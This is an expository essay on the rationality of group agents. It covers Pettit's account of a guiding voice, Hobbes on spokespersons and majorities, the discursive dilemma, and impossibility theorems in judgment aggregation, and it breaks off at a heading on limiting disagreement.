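# The rationality of group agents guided by a common voice

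## What a group agent is and what it means to follow a voice

A group agent is a group organised so that it pursues goals across varied circumstances, based on its representations of its situation. Commercial companies are the usual example, but churches, trade unions, political parties, social clubs and states also fit the definition. People say that a company wants to enter a market, or that a government believes a treaty is dead, and plan accordingly. But a group agent can act only through its members.

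When a political party wins an election, one minister may draft the tax bill while another negotiates with arms manufacturers and a third sets the budgets of all the remaining departments. Each decides alone what to do next, so their acts add up to a policy only if all three work from the same account of what the party believes and wants. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) argues that members get such an account by accepting the guidance of a voice. A voice is whatever the members treat as stating the group's beliefs, desires and intentions, and so as directing what they do in its name. It can come from a leader, a vote or a long discussion. Philosophers and theorists of voting disagree about whether any such source can give a group beliefs and desires that are coherent enough to act on.

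### What makes something an agent

Pettit defines an agent as a system that acts to bring about certain goals and keeps doing so when circumstances change. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but hardly anyone would call it an agent, because the sun's angle is about the only change it can adjust to.

A simple robot might have the single goal of setting fallen objects upright on a table. Its sensors scan the table for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side. Bottles differ in size, shape, distance and direction, so the robot needs a different sequence of rolling, gripping and lifting each time. To produce the right sequence, it must have an internal state that changes with the scene and steers its movements. That state is a representation, and the definition allows any kind of representation. In terms that go back to David Hume, the robot acts to fulfil a desire (objects upright)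 according to its beliefs (a bottle lies near the left-hand edge). To show that a company is an agent, one can therefore look for the same pattern in what the company does, without having to find a collective mind behind it.

On this account, an agent must meet three standards of rationality. First, its attitudes must fit the evidence. If odd lighting misleads the robot about where a bottle lies, it fails in what Pettit calls epistemic rationality. Second, its actions must fit its attitudes. If the robot correctly locates a glass at the table's edge and then knocks it to the floor, the failure is practical. Third, its attitudes must fit one another. The robot meets this standard easily because it has one goal and a handful of beliefs, but a group with many purposes needs a connected set of attitudes and habits of inference for updating them as circumstances or members change. An agent has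 to meet these standards reliably in normal conditions, not perfectly, so a robot that breaks the occasional glass is still an agent.

### Consistency, completeness and closure

Most of the formal work on voices concerns how attitudes fit together, and its basic unit is the judgment. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, which gave the subject its first formal model, List and Pettit (2002) treat judgment as all-or-nothing. Someone who judges that rain is 70 per cent likely fully accepts a proposition about likelihood; they do not partly accept that it will rain. Accepting a proposition ordinarily means believing it true, but List (2009) points out in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that it could also mean wanting it to be true, so the same framework can describe a group's goals.

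The agenda is the set of propositions, with their negations, on which the group must judge. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will raise defence spending, and that must decide in September whether to spend less on everything else. Let p be "we will cut taxes" and q be "we will raise defence spending", so that p-and-q is "we will do both". With their negations, these three propositions form an agenda of six. If the party has ruled out borrowing, the minister in charge of the other departments most needs to know about p-and-q, because if the party does both, the money has to come from those departments.

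The group's judgments are consistent if the accepted propositions can all be true together. They are complete if, for every proposition on the agenda, the group accepts either it or its negation. A group can fail to meet this requirement because declining to accept a proposition is not the same as accepting its negation. For example, a party that doesn't back a tax cut has not necessarily decided against one. The judgments are closed if the group accepts every proposition on the agenda that follows from the ones it has accepted.

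| Accepted propositions | Consistent | Complete | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, p-and-q | yes | yes | yes |
| p, not-q, not-(p-and-q) | yes | yes | yes |
| p, q, not-(p-and-q) | no | yes | no |
| p, q | yes | no | no |
| p | yes | no | yes |

There are eight ways to answer all three questions on this agenda, and only four of them are consistent.

Suppose the party accepts p, q and not-(p-and-q). The tax minister acts on p and drafts the cut. The defence minister acts on q and signs the contracts. The third minister acts on the rejection of p-and-q and leaves funding for hospitals and schools unchanged. All three have followed the party's judgments faithfully, but the budget cannot work. Better information would not help them, because the judgments they are acting on cannot all be true. A single person with those three beliefs would probably notice the inconsistency when working out the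 budget. In the party, each belief guides a different person, so the inconsistency may go unnoticed until the bills arrive.

Incompleteness is harmful because it leaves people without guidance. If the party accepts p but has no view on q, the defence minister can wait or guess, and a guess is the minister's policy, not the party's. List and Pettit allow that some gaps are harmless, but they think a group that can judge only when its members largely agree would mostly get nothing done and would be "in a state of suspended animation".

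When closure fails, the group has not accepted an answer that already follows from what it has accepted. The party has accepted p and accepted q, but has made no judgment on p-and-q. The third minister might draw the conclusion and start cutting hospital budgets. A colleague who finds those cuts intolerable might instead reason backwards that the party can't keep both promises and so must drop one. Logic permits either course, and members can't work out from the party's judgments which to take. Pettit allows that a voice need not spell out every consequence. If a group endorses p and also endorses "if p, then q", its members can be expected to conclude that q without being told, because they share an unspoken belief that the inference is good. That seems right for short steps that nobody minds taking, but it is less reassuring when the conclusion means that somebody loses a hospital.

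If a group's judgments are complete and consistent, they also satisfy closure. Suppose the propositions the group accepts entail a proposition r on the agenda, but the group does not accept r. By completeness, it must accept not-r. But not-r is inconsistent with propositions that entail r, so the group's judgments would be inconsistent. Closure is therefore a separate concern only for groups that leave some questions open.

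The literature has used "consistent" in different ways. In 2002 List and Pettit called a set of judgments consistent as long as it did not contain both a proposition and its negation. The trio p, q and not-(p-and-q) passes that test but fails closure, because it lacks p-and-q, which follows from p and q. The contradiction appears only once the group adds p-and-q. List's later definition requires that all the accepted propositions can be true together, so it counts the trio as inconsistent from the start.

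All these conditions are matters of logic, and a group could satisfy them while being entirely wrong about the world. They are worth satisfying because a group that violates them will go wrong whatever the world is like.

### Acting together without being an agent

People often act together without forming a group agent. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who see a child in danger in the water. Each wants to save the child, but none is able or willing to try alone. The obvious plan is to form a human chain out from the shore, and everyone can see that whoever starts will find enough others to join. So they form the chain and bring the child in. This is joint action because the strangers rescue the child together and intend to do so.

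Suppose the strangers had found a life raft nearby, or had met on a hike and seen the child stuck on a crumbling cliff edge. We can only guess how they would have responded, by asking what plan would have occurred to these helpful individuals, because the group isn't organised. It has a plan for this rescue but no procedure for making other plans. If the group were a lifeboat station with a coxswain and standing orders, its organisation would determine what it would do with a raft, though it might not determine what it would do at the cliff.

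Pettit does not say how much variety a group must be able to handle. The strangers could surely have coped with slightly deeper water, and no company is ready for everything. The test is whether there is a fact, even if an imprecise one, about how the group would adjust its beliefs and intentions across a significant range of situations, even as its members change. A group can pass this test without lasting long enough to adjust anything. A firm that closes in its first week was still an agent if its procedures would have guided such adjustments had it survived.

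### Acquiescence

Companies and beehives are both flexible, so flexibility does not distinguish them. Bees and ants find new nest sites, switch between food sources and respond to enemies, and the colony behaves much like a single animal. Yet each insect plays its part more or less mechanically, with no discretion. A flock of foraging birds may rely on even simpler behaviour. If every bird tends to move towards food it has detected and to stay within a certain distance of its neighbours, the flock will find food across many kinds of terrain.

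Pettit assumes that human beings could not form group agents like that, through dispositions they are unaware of. People can be primed and prompted, but they regard whatever they contribute to a group's purposes as their own action rather than a reflex, and as something others may blame them for or ask them to justify or excuse. This argument rests on how people understand what they do, so it leaves open how much of an office's daily coordination actually comes from habit and imitation. But it is enough to distinguish the groups most people have in mind when they ask what a company believes or who should answer for what it did.

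Acquiescence takes the place of instinct. Members acquiesce when they intentionally, though perhaps unwillingly, go along with what the voice requires. This involves both doing their own part and letting others do theirs. For example, the tax minister drafts the tax cut and lets the defence minister get on with the contracts.

Acquiescence must be intentional, but only in a weak sense. Someone who climbs dangerous mountains knowingly risks their health without aiming to. Similarly, an employee may follow instructions only for the wage, foreseeing that the work will help the company achieve its ends but not caring about those ends. This employee still counts as a member of the company. Someone who could not foresee that their work would help the company would be useful to it without being a member.

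Acquiescence also doesn't have to be voluntary. A worker who signs on because the alternative is starvation has no real choice. The worker will probably still sign willingly if the pay and conditions are generous, and unwillingly if they are exploitative, but becomes a member in both cases. Pettit therefore warns against associating acquiescence with social contract theory, which grounds political authority in the consent of the governed. Calling something a group agent describes how it works without implying that it is legitimate. It also leaves open how hard an unwilling member will try.

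### Dictating and reporting

Members who are willing to go along still need guidance on what part each should play, and those parts must combine into the conduct of an agent. The voice provides this guidance. Pettit's central claim is that the voice dictates the group's attitudes rather than reporting them.

When the voice that a party's members have authorised announces a tax cut, the announcement gives the party the intention to cut taxes. It does not describe an intention the party already had, so it cannot be correct or mistaken as a report can. A journalist who writes that the party intends to cut taxes is reporting, and whether the report is correct depends on whether the party already has that intention.

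Each member intends, when acting in the group's name, to act as the group requires, and the voice determines what the group requires. So when the voice ascribes a belief or an intention to the group, the members begin to act as a group with that attitude would. On the robot's model, having beliefs and desires means acting reliably in the pattern they would produce, so the group comes to have the attitude that the voice ascribed to it. This works only while the members acquiesce. A party leader whose ministers have all walked out can go on announcing policies, but the announcements will not give the party any intentions.

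As a result, a group has fewer excuses than a person for not acting as it said it would. A person who says "I intend to come" and then stays at home can claim to have changed their mind, or to have misread it in the first place. A group cannot claim to have misread its mind, because its voice did not rely on evidence about what the group thought. Pettit concludes that whenever a group states an attitude through its voice, it commits itself to that attitude in a way that merely reporting it would not. If the group values a reputation for keeping its word enough, it can also give up the excuse of having changed its mind about an intention. It cannot do this with beliefs, because they have to follow data that the group does not control.

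The voice can determine that the party believes a tax cut will pay for itself, but not whether it will. A voice that ignores the evidence will mislead the ministers as badly as odd lighting misleads the robot. Contradictions are, if anything, worse. If a reporter gives a contradictory account of what a group thinks, one can set the account aside and look at what the group really thinks. But if the voice dictates contradictory beliefs, and dictation alone settles what the group thinks, the members have no better version to use instead.

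Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century political philosopher, thought that a group could adopt the voice of one person or of its own majority. Later formal results show that majority voting can lead a group to contradict itself, as can almost any other procedure that settles each proposition by the members' views on that proposition alone. Some theorists keep a fixed rule but let it draw on members' views of several propositions at once, for instance by putting the premises to a vote and deducing the conclusion. Pettit would have the members construct a voice by voting provisionally, checking the result against what they have already accepted, and revising where the two conflict. Others question whether a group has to be consistent at all, or has to build its judgments out of its members' judgments. Still others replace yes-or-no judgments with degrees of belief and strengths of desire. Some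 critics doubt that a voice settles what a group believes, and some expect members to manipulate the voice instead of following it. Where the members are AI systems sharing a task, it is an open question whether anything they do amounts to acquiescence.

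## The single spokesperson and the majority as ready-made voices

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes explains how a crowd can come to act as one person. Chapter 16 distinguishes an actor, who speaks for someone else, from the author, who owns what the actor says. A merchant who authorises an attorney to sign a contract must keep it as if the merchant had signed it. A crowd becomes one person when every member separately gives the same representative this authority. The members don't have to agree, because "it is the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented" that makes them one.

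The representative can be an individual or an assembly, and the majority of an assembly speaks for everyone. Pettit calls both voices ready-made. A spokesperson has a will before the group adopts it, and a majority result follows mechanically from the members' separate votes, so the members do not have to work out together what the group thinks.

### One person speaking for everyone

In a company of merchants run on Hobbes's first model, the spokesperson states the company's goals and its view of its circumstances, revises both when news arrives, and tells each member what to do. As Pettit notes, though, the spokesperson could leave routine matters to standing procedures and step in only when something goes wrong.

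This arrangement would suit the three ministers who have to reconcile a tax cut, a rise in defence spending and everyone else's budget. All three would take instructions from the same person, who would know about both promises and could see that they had to be funded. The spokesperson could also fill gaps quickly, without calling a meeting.

The group's judgments would then be as consistent as one person can make them, though not perfectly consistent. In an article on courts with several judges, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) imagine Liza, the only judge in a small state. Liza settles an obscure point of tort law (the law of civil wrongs) in her 51st case and doesn't meet it again until her 451st. By then she may realise that a long line of her own contract decisions implies the opposite answer. She can't both stand by case 51 and bring the law into line with the contract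 decisions. Still, she is well placed to notice the conflict and has the authority to resolve it.

Pettit objects that the model may not describe a group agent at all. A dictator who gets others to pursue the dictator's desires, according to the dictator's beliefs, may just be one individual acting through other people. For example, a collector might employ buyers, drivers and a bookkeeper. We can explain everything the staff do together by what the collector wants and believes, so treating the group as a further agent adds nothing to the explanation.

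The objection works against the collector, but it is much weaker when the spokesperson holds an office. Hobbes borrows the idea of representation from the theatre, and quotes Cicero's remark that he bears three persons: himself, his adversary and the judge. An overseer can likewise speak for a hospital, and one who privately thinks the hospital should close but sets its budget to keep it open is acting on the hospital's goals. One person could even be the sole spokesperson for two charities with opposed aims, and we could not then infer both charities' goals from that person's own desires. Hobbes also allows members to limit what their representative may do in their name, and they are not responsible for anything the representative does beyond those limits.

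If a spokesperson dies and the successor takes over the existing commitments, the members keep pursuing the same goals, although the individual who was allegedly the real agent is gone. Pettit requires a group agent to have this stability across changes of personnel. So the objection that the spokesperson is the real agent seems to succeed where the members only obey a particular person, and to fail where the spokesperson's mandate passes to a successor.

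But a lasting office loses some of the model's main advantage, because a new leader inherits the old leader's promises. If the old leader promised to cut taxes and the new one, who never liked the idea, promises to raise defence spending and protect every other budget, the party has contradicted itself even though neither leader has. Someone has to check new statements against old ones, and having a single spokesperson doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

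### The voice of the greater number

Hobbes defends majority rule by treating votes as voices that cancel out. If four members of an assembly vote yes and seven vote no, the four yeses cancel four of the noes. The three remaining noes are uncontradicted, so they are the assembly's only voice.

Hobbes worried about assemblies that fail to reach a decision. An assembly with an even number of members will often tie, and is then "mute and incapable of action". He allows that a tie sometimes settles the matter. If a court divides equally on whether to condemn someone, it has absolved them, since failing to condemn is absolving. An assembly in which every member has a veto is worse, because it tends to reach no decision on the questions that matter most. Hobbes thought such an assembly especially unfit to govern in wartime. If an odd number of voters decide by simple majority and nobody abstains,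 they answer every yes-or-no question put to them, so the group's judgments are complete.

Majority rule also treats the members as equals, because each vote counts the same and the group's view changes only when enough members change theirs. The complaint about empowering one individual doesn't apply, since it may be that no one holds all of the majority's views. John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau disagreed with Hobbes about a great deal, but they also accepted the majority as a voice that could guide a political community. The model doesn't require everyone to vote on everything. Pettit points out that a full assembly could settle the group's constitution and leave particular decisions to majorities in smaller committees.

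Majorities are also steadier than critics sometimes suppose. Some legal theorists had argued that a court whose judges follow different rules would switch between contradictory rules. Kornhauser and Sager reply with the example of a court of three judges who disagree completely about free speech. By majority vote, the court upholds a ban on misleading advertisements but strikes down bans on leaflets in public places and on companies taking part in referendum campaigns, a combination that none of the judges would have reached alone. Yet if any of these cases comes back, the same judges will vote the same way, so the court will give the same answer.

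That is enough for a litigant who wants to know how the court will treat a leaflet, but the members of a group agent need more because they often have to combine the group's answers to different questions.

### The discursive dilemma

Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Let p be "there was a valid contract" and q be "the defendant broke it". The law makes the defendant liable if and only if p-and-q is true.

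| | p: valid contract | q: breach | p-and-q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. Judge 1 accepts both propositions and therefore finds the defendant liable. Judge 2 sees a contract but no breach, and Judge 3 sees a breach but no contract, so both reject liability. Two of the three judges accept p and two accept q, but only one accepts p-and-q. If the court adopts the majority view on every proposition, it holds that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it, but denies that both are true, as liability requires.

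This can happen because different people make up the two majorities. Judges 1 and 2 form the majority for p, judges 1 and 3 form the majority for q, and only Judge 1 belongs to both. Hobbes's cancelling of votes works on one column at a time, without comparing them. The judges could avoid this by voting only on p and q and deducing the verdict, but then they would find the defendant liable even though two of the three think the defendant should win.

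Kornhauser and Sager introduced the problem in 1986 with an imaginary criminal appeal, in which the defendant gives two grounds for overturning a conviction, a coerced confession and discriminatory jury selection. One judge accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and a third accepts neither. Each ground fails by two votes to one, so a court that votes issue by issue upholds the conviction, even though two of the three judges believe the trial was unfair. Kornhauser and Sager found it troubling to keep someone in prison under those circumstances, but they also saw a case for voting on issues, since it helps a court develop a unified account of what counts as, say, a coerced confession.

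In 1993 Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox, because legal doctrine connects the issues to the outcome. They thought neither way of counting was always better, but they objected to letting a case depend on a choice of voting method that nobody had thought about. They argued that judges in this position should deliberately decide which method to use.

Most groups, unlike courts, have no doctrines specifying which issues bear on which verdicts. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, argued that they can still face the problem. He prefers the word "discursive" because the problem can arise in any group that bases its judgments on reasons, and "dilemma" because it is a hard choice and not strictly a paradox. The members can follow the majority on every proposition and risk contradicting themselves as a group, or keep the group's judgments consistent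 and risk adopting a view that most of them reject.

In one of Pettit's examples, the workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should give it up if the danger is serious and the protection would work. A majority thinks the danger is serious and a different majority thinks the protection would work, yet most of the workers vote to keep the pay rise. Many organisations, such as promotions committees and trusts, face decisions of this kind because someone has told them what to consider. Others, such as a political movement drafting a programme, want shared reasons for their own sake.

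Pettit's more ambitious claim concerns groups whose members have no interest in agreeing on reasons and may vote for the same policy on different grounds. If such a group pursues its purposes for any length of time, it builds up a record of judgments that constrain later ones. Once a party has committed itself to lower taxes and higher defence spending, its earlier votes act as premises for the next budget, even if nobody intended them to. The members then have to follow the record, revise it, or accept a contradiction.

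Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, agree that this pattern of opinion can arise in any group of three or more, but they doubt that it always matters. They imagine three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia and Lisa care only about the food, while Jane cares only about convenience. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food. Lisa and Jane think the rib restaurant does, but Jane wants the bistro because it is around the corner. If the friends voted on reasons, they would decide that food is what counts and that the ribs are better, which would send them to the rib restaurant. If they voted on where to eat, they would choose the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think they should obviously go to the bistro, because each friend has the last word on her own preferences and nobody needs to justify them. A judgment, such as a ruling on whether a contract is valid, is different because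 it has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on what the judge would like.

The example limits Pettit's generalisation, but perhaps not by much. The friends aren't a group agent, and nothing they decide tonight binds them next week. If they formed a supper club and put on record that it chooses for quality and that the rib restaurant is better, whoever made the next booking would have a problem. A group agent has beliefs as well as wants, and its members act on the record even when they don't care how a particular vote came out. Some philosophers argue that a group can tolerate such inconsistencies, but its members would still need a way to know which judgment to follow.

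### How often majorities contradict themselves

On the agenda of p, q and p-and-q, a consistent person can take one of four positions: accept both p and q, only p, only q, or neither. Three members can therefore combine their positions in 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 ways. In 16 of these, p and q both win a majority. In ten of the 16, at least two members accept both propositions, so p-and-q wins as well and there is no conflict. In the other six, one member accepts both, one accepts only p and one accepts only q, as in the contract case, so p-and-q loses. There are six such combinations because three people can divide three positions among themselves in six ways. If each member picks a position at random, the chance of an inconsistent majority is 6/64, or just over 9 per cent.

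The chance that the majority contradicts itself rises as the group grows. In a large group whose members choose at random, p and q each win about half the time, independently, so both win about a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the members accept both, so p-and-q almost always loses, and the majority contradicts itself almost every time p and q both win. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, puts the chance at about 22 per cent for 11 members and 25 per cent for 31, after which it barely changes.

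Real people don't choose their opinions at random, and List shows that in large groups, small departures from randomness make an enormous difference to the chance that the majority is inconsistent. The table gives some of his results. The first column shows the percentage chance that a member holds each position, in the order both p and q, only p, only q, neither. The other columns show the percentage chance that the majority is inconsistent.

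| Chance of each position | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 9 | 22 | 25 | 25 |
| 26, 25, 25, 24 | 10 | 24 | 34 | 54 |
| 24, 27, 25, 24 | 10 | 21 | 24 | 19 |
| 49, 20, 20, 11 | 12 | 36 | 58 | 74 |
| 51, 20, 20, 9 | 12 | 34 | 42 | 26 |
| 33, 33, 33, 1 | 22 | 62 | over 99 | over 99 |

If a member is more likely than not to accept p, more likely than not to accept q, but less likely than not to accept both, the chance of inconsistency approaches certainty as the group grows. If any of these three probabilities falls on the other side of one half, the chance approaches zero. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the actual shares of opinion match the underlying probabilities more closely in larger groups. The fourth and fifth rows differ by only two percentage points in how likely a member is to accept both propositions,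 but the chance of inconsistency approaches certainty in the fourth and zero in the fifth.

Better-informed members do not always solve the problem, as one of List's results shows. Suppose p and q are both true, and each member has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each, independently. A large group will almost certainly accept p and accept q. But only about 36 per cent of its members (0.6 × 0.6) will be right about both, so it will almost certainly reject p-and-q. To avoid this inconsistency, members must be right about each premise more than about 71 per cent of the time, because 0.71 squared is roughly one half. If the conclusion depends on ten true premises instead of two, they must be right about each one about 93 per cent of the time. When at least one of the two premises is false, members who do better than chance will tend to reject that premise, and the problem disappears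 in large groups.

List compares this with Condorcet's better-known paradox, in which majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Under similar assumptions about moderately competent voters, such cycles become vanishingly rare in large groups, while inconsistent judgments can become almost certain. As suggestive evidence, List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of three related environmental propositions on the California ballot in 1990. Voters passed two and rejected one, but fewer than 6 per cent of those sampled had voted for that combination. The result shows how few people may agree with everything a majority decides, though it wasn't a contradiction, because nothing further depended on the three propositions together.

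These calculations assume that every member has the same probabilities and that members form their opinions independently. List notes that similar results hold, with some changes, when members' probabilities differ and when their opinions depend on one another in certain ways. Correlation can raise or lower the frequency.

A single member's views on p and q may be connected. Suppose 55 per cent of a party's members want the tax cut and 55 per cent want the rise in defence spending. If these are the same people, 55 per cent want both and the majority is consistent. But if 45 per cent want only the tax cut, 45 per cent want only the defence rise and 10 per cent want both, a majority backs each policy while 90 per cent of members reject doing both. Even if the two opinions were unrelated, only about 30 per cent would want both. Inconsistency is therefore less likely when members tend to want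 both policies or neither, and more likely when they see the two goals as rivals.

Members' opinions may also depend on one another's. If a parliament of 303 consists of three equal blocs that each vote as one, it behaves like a group of three. If the blocs' positions are chosen at random, the chance of inconsistency is 9 per cent rather than 25. But blocs usually have settled positions. If one bloc always wants both measures, another only the tax cut and the third only the defence money, the parliament will contradict itself every time the subject comes up.

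There is little evidence of this inconsistency from real courts. In *Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court*, Friedman and Weymark (2021) find it surprising that researchers have identified so few examples there, given how hard the Court's cases are and how often its justices reach the same verdict for different reasons. One example is *McDonald v. City of Chicago*, the 2010 gun-rights case. Researchers may have found so few partly because the Court votes on the outcome of a case and not on each issue. Its published opinions show each justice's preferred outcome, but a justice may never state a view on some of the issues that decide the case. The inconsistency could therefore be more common than the known examples suggest.

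Cases about precedent provide a few more examples. The justices may have to decide whether an earlier ruling is good law, whether it applies, and whether to uphold it. David Cohen, a legal scholar, found eleven cases before 2010 in which majorities of the Court in effect answered yes to the first two questions and no to the third. Friedman and Weymark argue for a twelfth, *Coleman v. Court of Appeals of Maryland* (2012), though whether it counts depends on how one reads Justice Scalia's separate opinion.

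Even a low rate of inconsistency would add up for a group that has to keep acting on its past judgments. Suppose three people vote on ten unrelated sets of propositions, each with the form p, q and p-and-q, and each person chooses consistent positions at random. The chance that the majority's judgments contradict each other on at least one set is about 63 per cent.

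## What issue-by-issue voting can and cannot guarantee

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a group whose majorities contradict each other cannot solve the problem just by changing how many votes a proposition needs. Whether the group requires support from a sizeable minority, two-thirds of its members, or all of them, its judgments will not always be complete and consistent, because it still settles each proposition separately.

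### The theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns procedures that take in the members' judgments on an agenda and give back the group's. The group must have at least two members, and the agenda must contain at least two separate propositions p and q, their conjunction p-and-q, and the negations of all three. List and Pettit place three conditions on the procedure:

- *Universal domain*: it works for every possible combination of members' judgments, so long as each member's own judgments are complete and consistent.
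- *Anonymity*: if members swap judgments with one another, the group's judgments stay the same.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that meets these conditions always produces complete and consistent judgments. (List and Pettit also require closure, because they define consistency more weakly.) Majority voting meets all three conditions. So do two-thirds voting, unanimity and even a rule by which the group accepts whatever a minority accepts.

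The contract case proves the theorem for three members. Two judges accept p (there was a valid contract), two accept q (the defendant broke it), and two accept not-(p-and-q). Each proposition's negation has one supporter. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes matters, and that a number sufficient to accept one proposition is sufficient to accept any other.

If two votes are enough to accept a proposition, the court accepts p, q and not-(p-and-q), which cannot all be true. If two votes are not enough, the court does not accept p, so by completeness it must accept not-p, which has one vote. One vote must then be enough for any proposition, including p-and-q, so the court holds both that there was no valid contract and that there was a valid contract which the defendant broke. The court contradicts itself in both cases, so every rule fails.

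The proof extends to five members if we add one who accepts both p and q and one who accepts neither. Each of p, q and not-(p-and-q) gains one vote, and so does each of their negations, so the same argument applies. Adding more such pairs covers every odd number. Even numbers are easier, because half the members may accept p-and-q while the other half reject it. Then p-and-q and its negation have equal support, and the group must accept both or neither.

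Universal domain requires a procedure to work for every combination of judgments, so a procedure that fails for even one combination does not meet it. The theorem therefore does not show that contradictions are likely, and a group whose members mostly think alike might vote issue by issue for years without reaching one. But the group would have no guarantee of this, and it could not predict a contradiction from the vote totals for p and q, because those totals don't show how many members accept both.

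List and Pettit think universal domain and anonymity are hard to object to, but concede that systematicity is demanding. Although it may seem odd, groups that have already voted on p and on q often end up voting separately on p-and-q when the questions come up months apart, as they did for the party that promised a tax cut in January and more defence spending in June.

### From equal votes to a dictator

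Later theorems show that dropping the anonymity condition does not help. Without it, a group could give its chair extra votes, or require a majority in each of two chambers, without handing all power to one person. But Pauly and van Hees (2006), in *Logical Constraints on Judgement Aggregation*, proved that if a method uses only members' judgments on the proposition in question, it can combine their judgments consistently only by making one of them a dictator. A dictator here is a member whose judgments become the group's whatever anyone else thinks.

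In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) worked out which agendas lead to this result. Their proof is easiest to follow on the agenda of p, q and p-and-q. Call a coalition of members "winning" on a proposition if the group accepts the proposition when exactly those members accept it. Under systematicity, the same coalitions win on every proposition. Assume also that the group accepts whatever all its members accept.

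The overlap of any two winning coalitions must also be a winning coalition. If exactly the members of one accept p and exactly the members of the other accept q, the group accepts both propositions, so it must accept p-and-q, even though only the members who belong to both coalitions accept it. By the same reasoning, the overlap of all the winning coalitions is a winning coalition. It can't be empty, because then the group would accept propositions that every member rejects.

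Suppose this final overlap contains two people, Ann and Ben. If Ann alone accepts some proposition, completeness requires the group to side either with her or with everyone else. If it sides with her, she wins without Ben, so Ben does not belong to every winning coalition. If it sides with the others, they win without Ann, so Ann does not belong to every winning coalition. Either result contradicts the assumption that both are in the overlap, so it contains exactly one person, whose support is both necessary and sufficient to win.

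Majority voting among three judges fails the requirement that the overlap of any two winning coalitions must also win. Judges 1 and 2 form a winning coalition, and so do judges 1 and 3, so Judge 1 would have to win alone. But judges 2 and 3 can outvote Judge 1. Giving the chair extra votes would change which coalitions win, but their overlaps would still have to win, and repeatedly taking overlaps would still leave one person.

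When Dietrich and List drop the assumption about unanimous support, they find one further possibility, a group that always believes the opposite of what one particular member believes. Such a group can be inconsistent on p, q and p-and-q. If the member accepts p but rejects q and p-and-q, the group has to reject p while accepting p-and-q.

### What the agenda must be like

If the propositions on an agenda are logically unconnected, majority judgments on them cannot contradict one another. The theorems depend on logical connections, which Dietrich and List describe using minimal inconsistent sets. A set of propositions is minimal inconsistent if its members cannot all be true, but removing any one of them makes the rest consistent. The propositions p, q and not-(p-and-q) form such a set.

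The version of the theorem that assumes systematicity requires the agenda to contain a minimal inconsistent set of at least three propositions. The agenda must also contain a minimal inconsistent set that becomes consistent when an even number of its propositions are negated. The set containing p, q and not-(p-and-q) meets both requirements, since negating p and q gives not-p, not-q and not-(p-and-q), which can all be true.

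Without the requirement about even numbers, there would be exceptions. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List 2007) gives the example of a government of three that must judge whether a country has weapons of mass destruction, whether to take action against it, and whether to act if and only if it has the weapons. Majority voting can produce a contradiction here. Suppose instead that the government accepts a proposition exactly when an odd number of its members accept it. In the example, one member believes the country has the weapons, two favour action, and two accept the "if and only if" principle. The government would conclude that the weapons exist, that it should not act, and that the principle is wrong. These judgments are consistent. On this agenda, the rule always gives consistent and complete judgments when the number of members is odd, and it treats every member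 alike. It is unappealing, however, because a proposition with one supporter passes but then fails if a second member is persuaded.

Systematicity also requires the same rule for every proposition, which many organisations would reject because they often demand more support for changing their constitution than for ordinary business. Independence is weaker. It requires only that the group's judgment on each proposition depend on members' judgments on that proposition and no others, so the rule may vary between propositions.

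If independence replaces systematicity, a group voting on p, q and p-and-q no longer has to have a dictator. The group can require unanimity to accept any of these three propositions and a single vote to accept any of their negations. If everyone accepts p and everyone accepts q, then everyone accepts p-and-q, and so does the group. If anyone rejects p, the group rejects both p and p-and-q. The results are always complete and consistent, and all members have equal power.

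No other thresholds work. Suppose a group of n members requires P votes to accept p, Q to accept q and B to accept p-and-q. To accept exactly one of each proposition and its negation, the group must set the threshold for not-(p-and-q) at n + 1 − B, and likewise for the other negations. B can't be lower than P or Q, or the group might accept p-and-q while rejecting p or q. Each member can consistently accept at most two of p, q and not-(p-and-q), so these three propositions get at most 2n votes in total. To prevent the group from accepting all three, their thresholds must add up to more than 2n, so P + Q must be at least n + B. Since B is at least as large as P, Q must be n. By the same reasoning, P must be n, and so must B.

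The surviving rule gives every member a veto, so one doubter can make the party reject the tax cut rather than leave the question open. The result also depends on the wording. If the agenda contained "we will keep taxes as they are" in place of p, one member who wants lower taxes could make the party reject keeping them as they are.

Some agendas rule out even vetoes of this kind. Dietrich and List's second theorem assumes independence instead of systematicity, and also that unanimous support is enough for the group to accept a proposition. It applies when a chain of inferences leads from any proposition on the agenda to any other, where each inference may use further propositions from the agenda as premises. A coalition that wins on one proposition must then win on the next in the chain, so the same coalitions win on every proposition and systematicity follows. The agenda of p, q and p-and-q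 does not meet this condition. One can infer p-and-q from p with the help of q, and not-q from p with the help of not-(p-and-q), but no chain leads from a negated proposition to one without a negation. A group can therefore treat the two kinds differently.

Rankings do have chains running in every direction. Given that y is better than z, "x is better than y" implies "x is better than z". If there are no ties, denying that x is better than y means that y is better than x, so chains also lead back from negations. Dietrich and List use this to derive a result by the economist Kenneth Arrow about rules that combine members' rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair of options only by how members rank that pair, it must be a dictatorship. List and Pettit had found that their own theorem was related to Arrow's, but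 that neither followed trivially from the other. Dietrich and List's second theorem includes Arrow's as a special case when rankings have no ties, and gives a slightly weaker version of it when they do.

### Limiting disagreement

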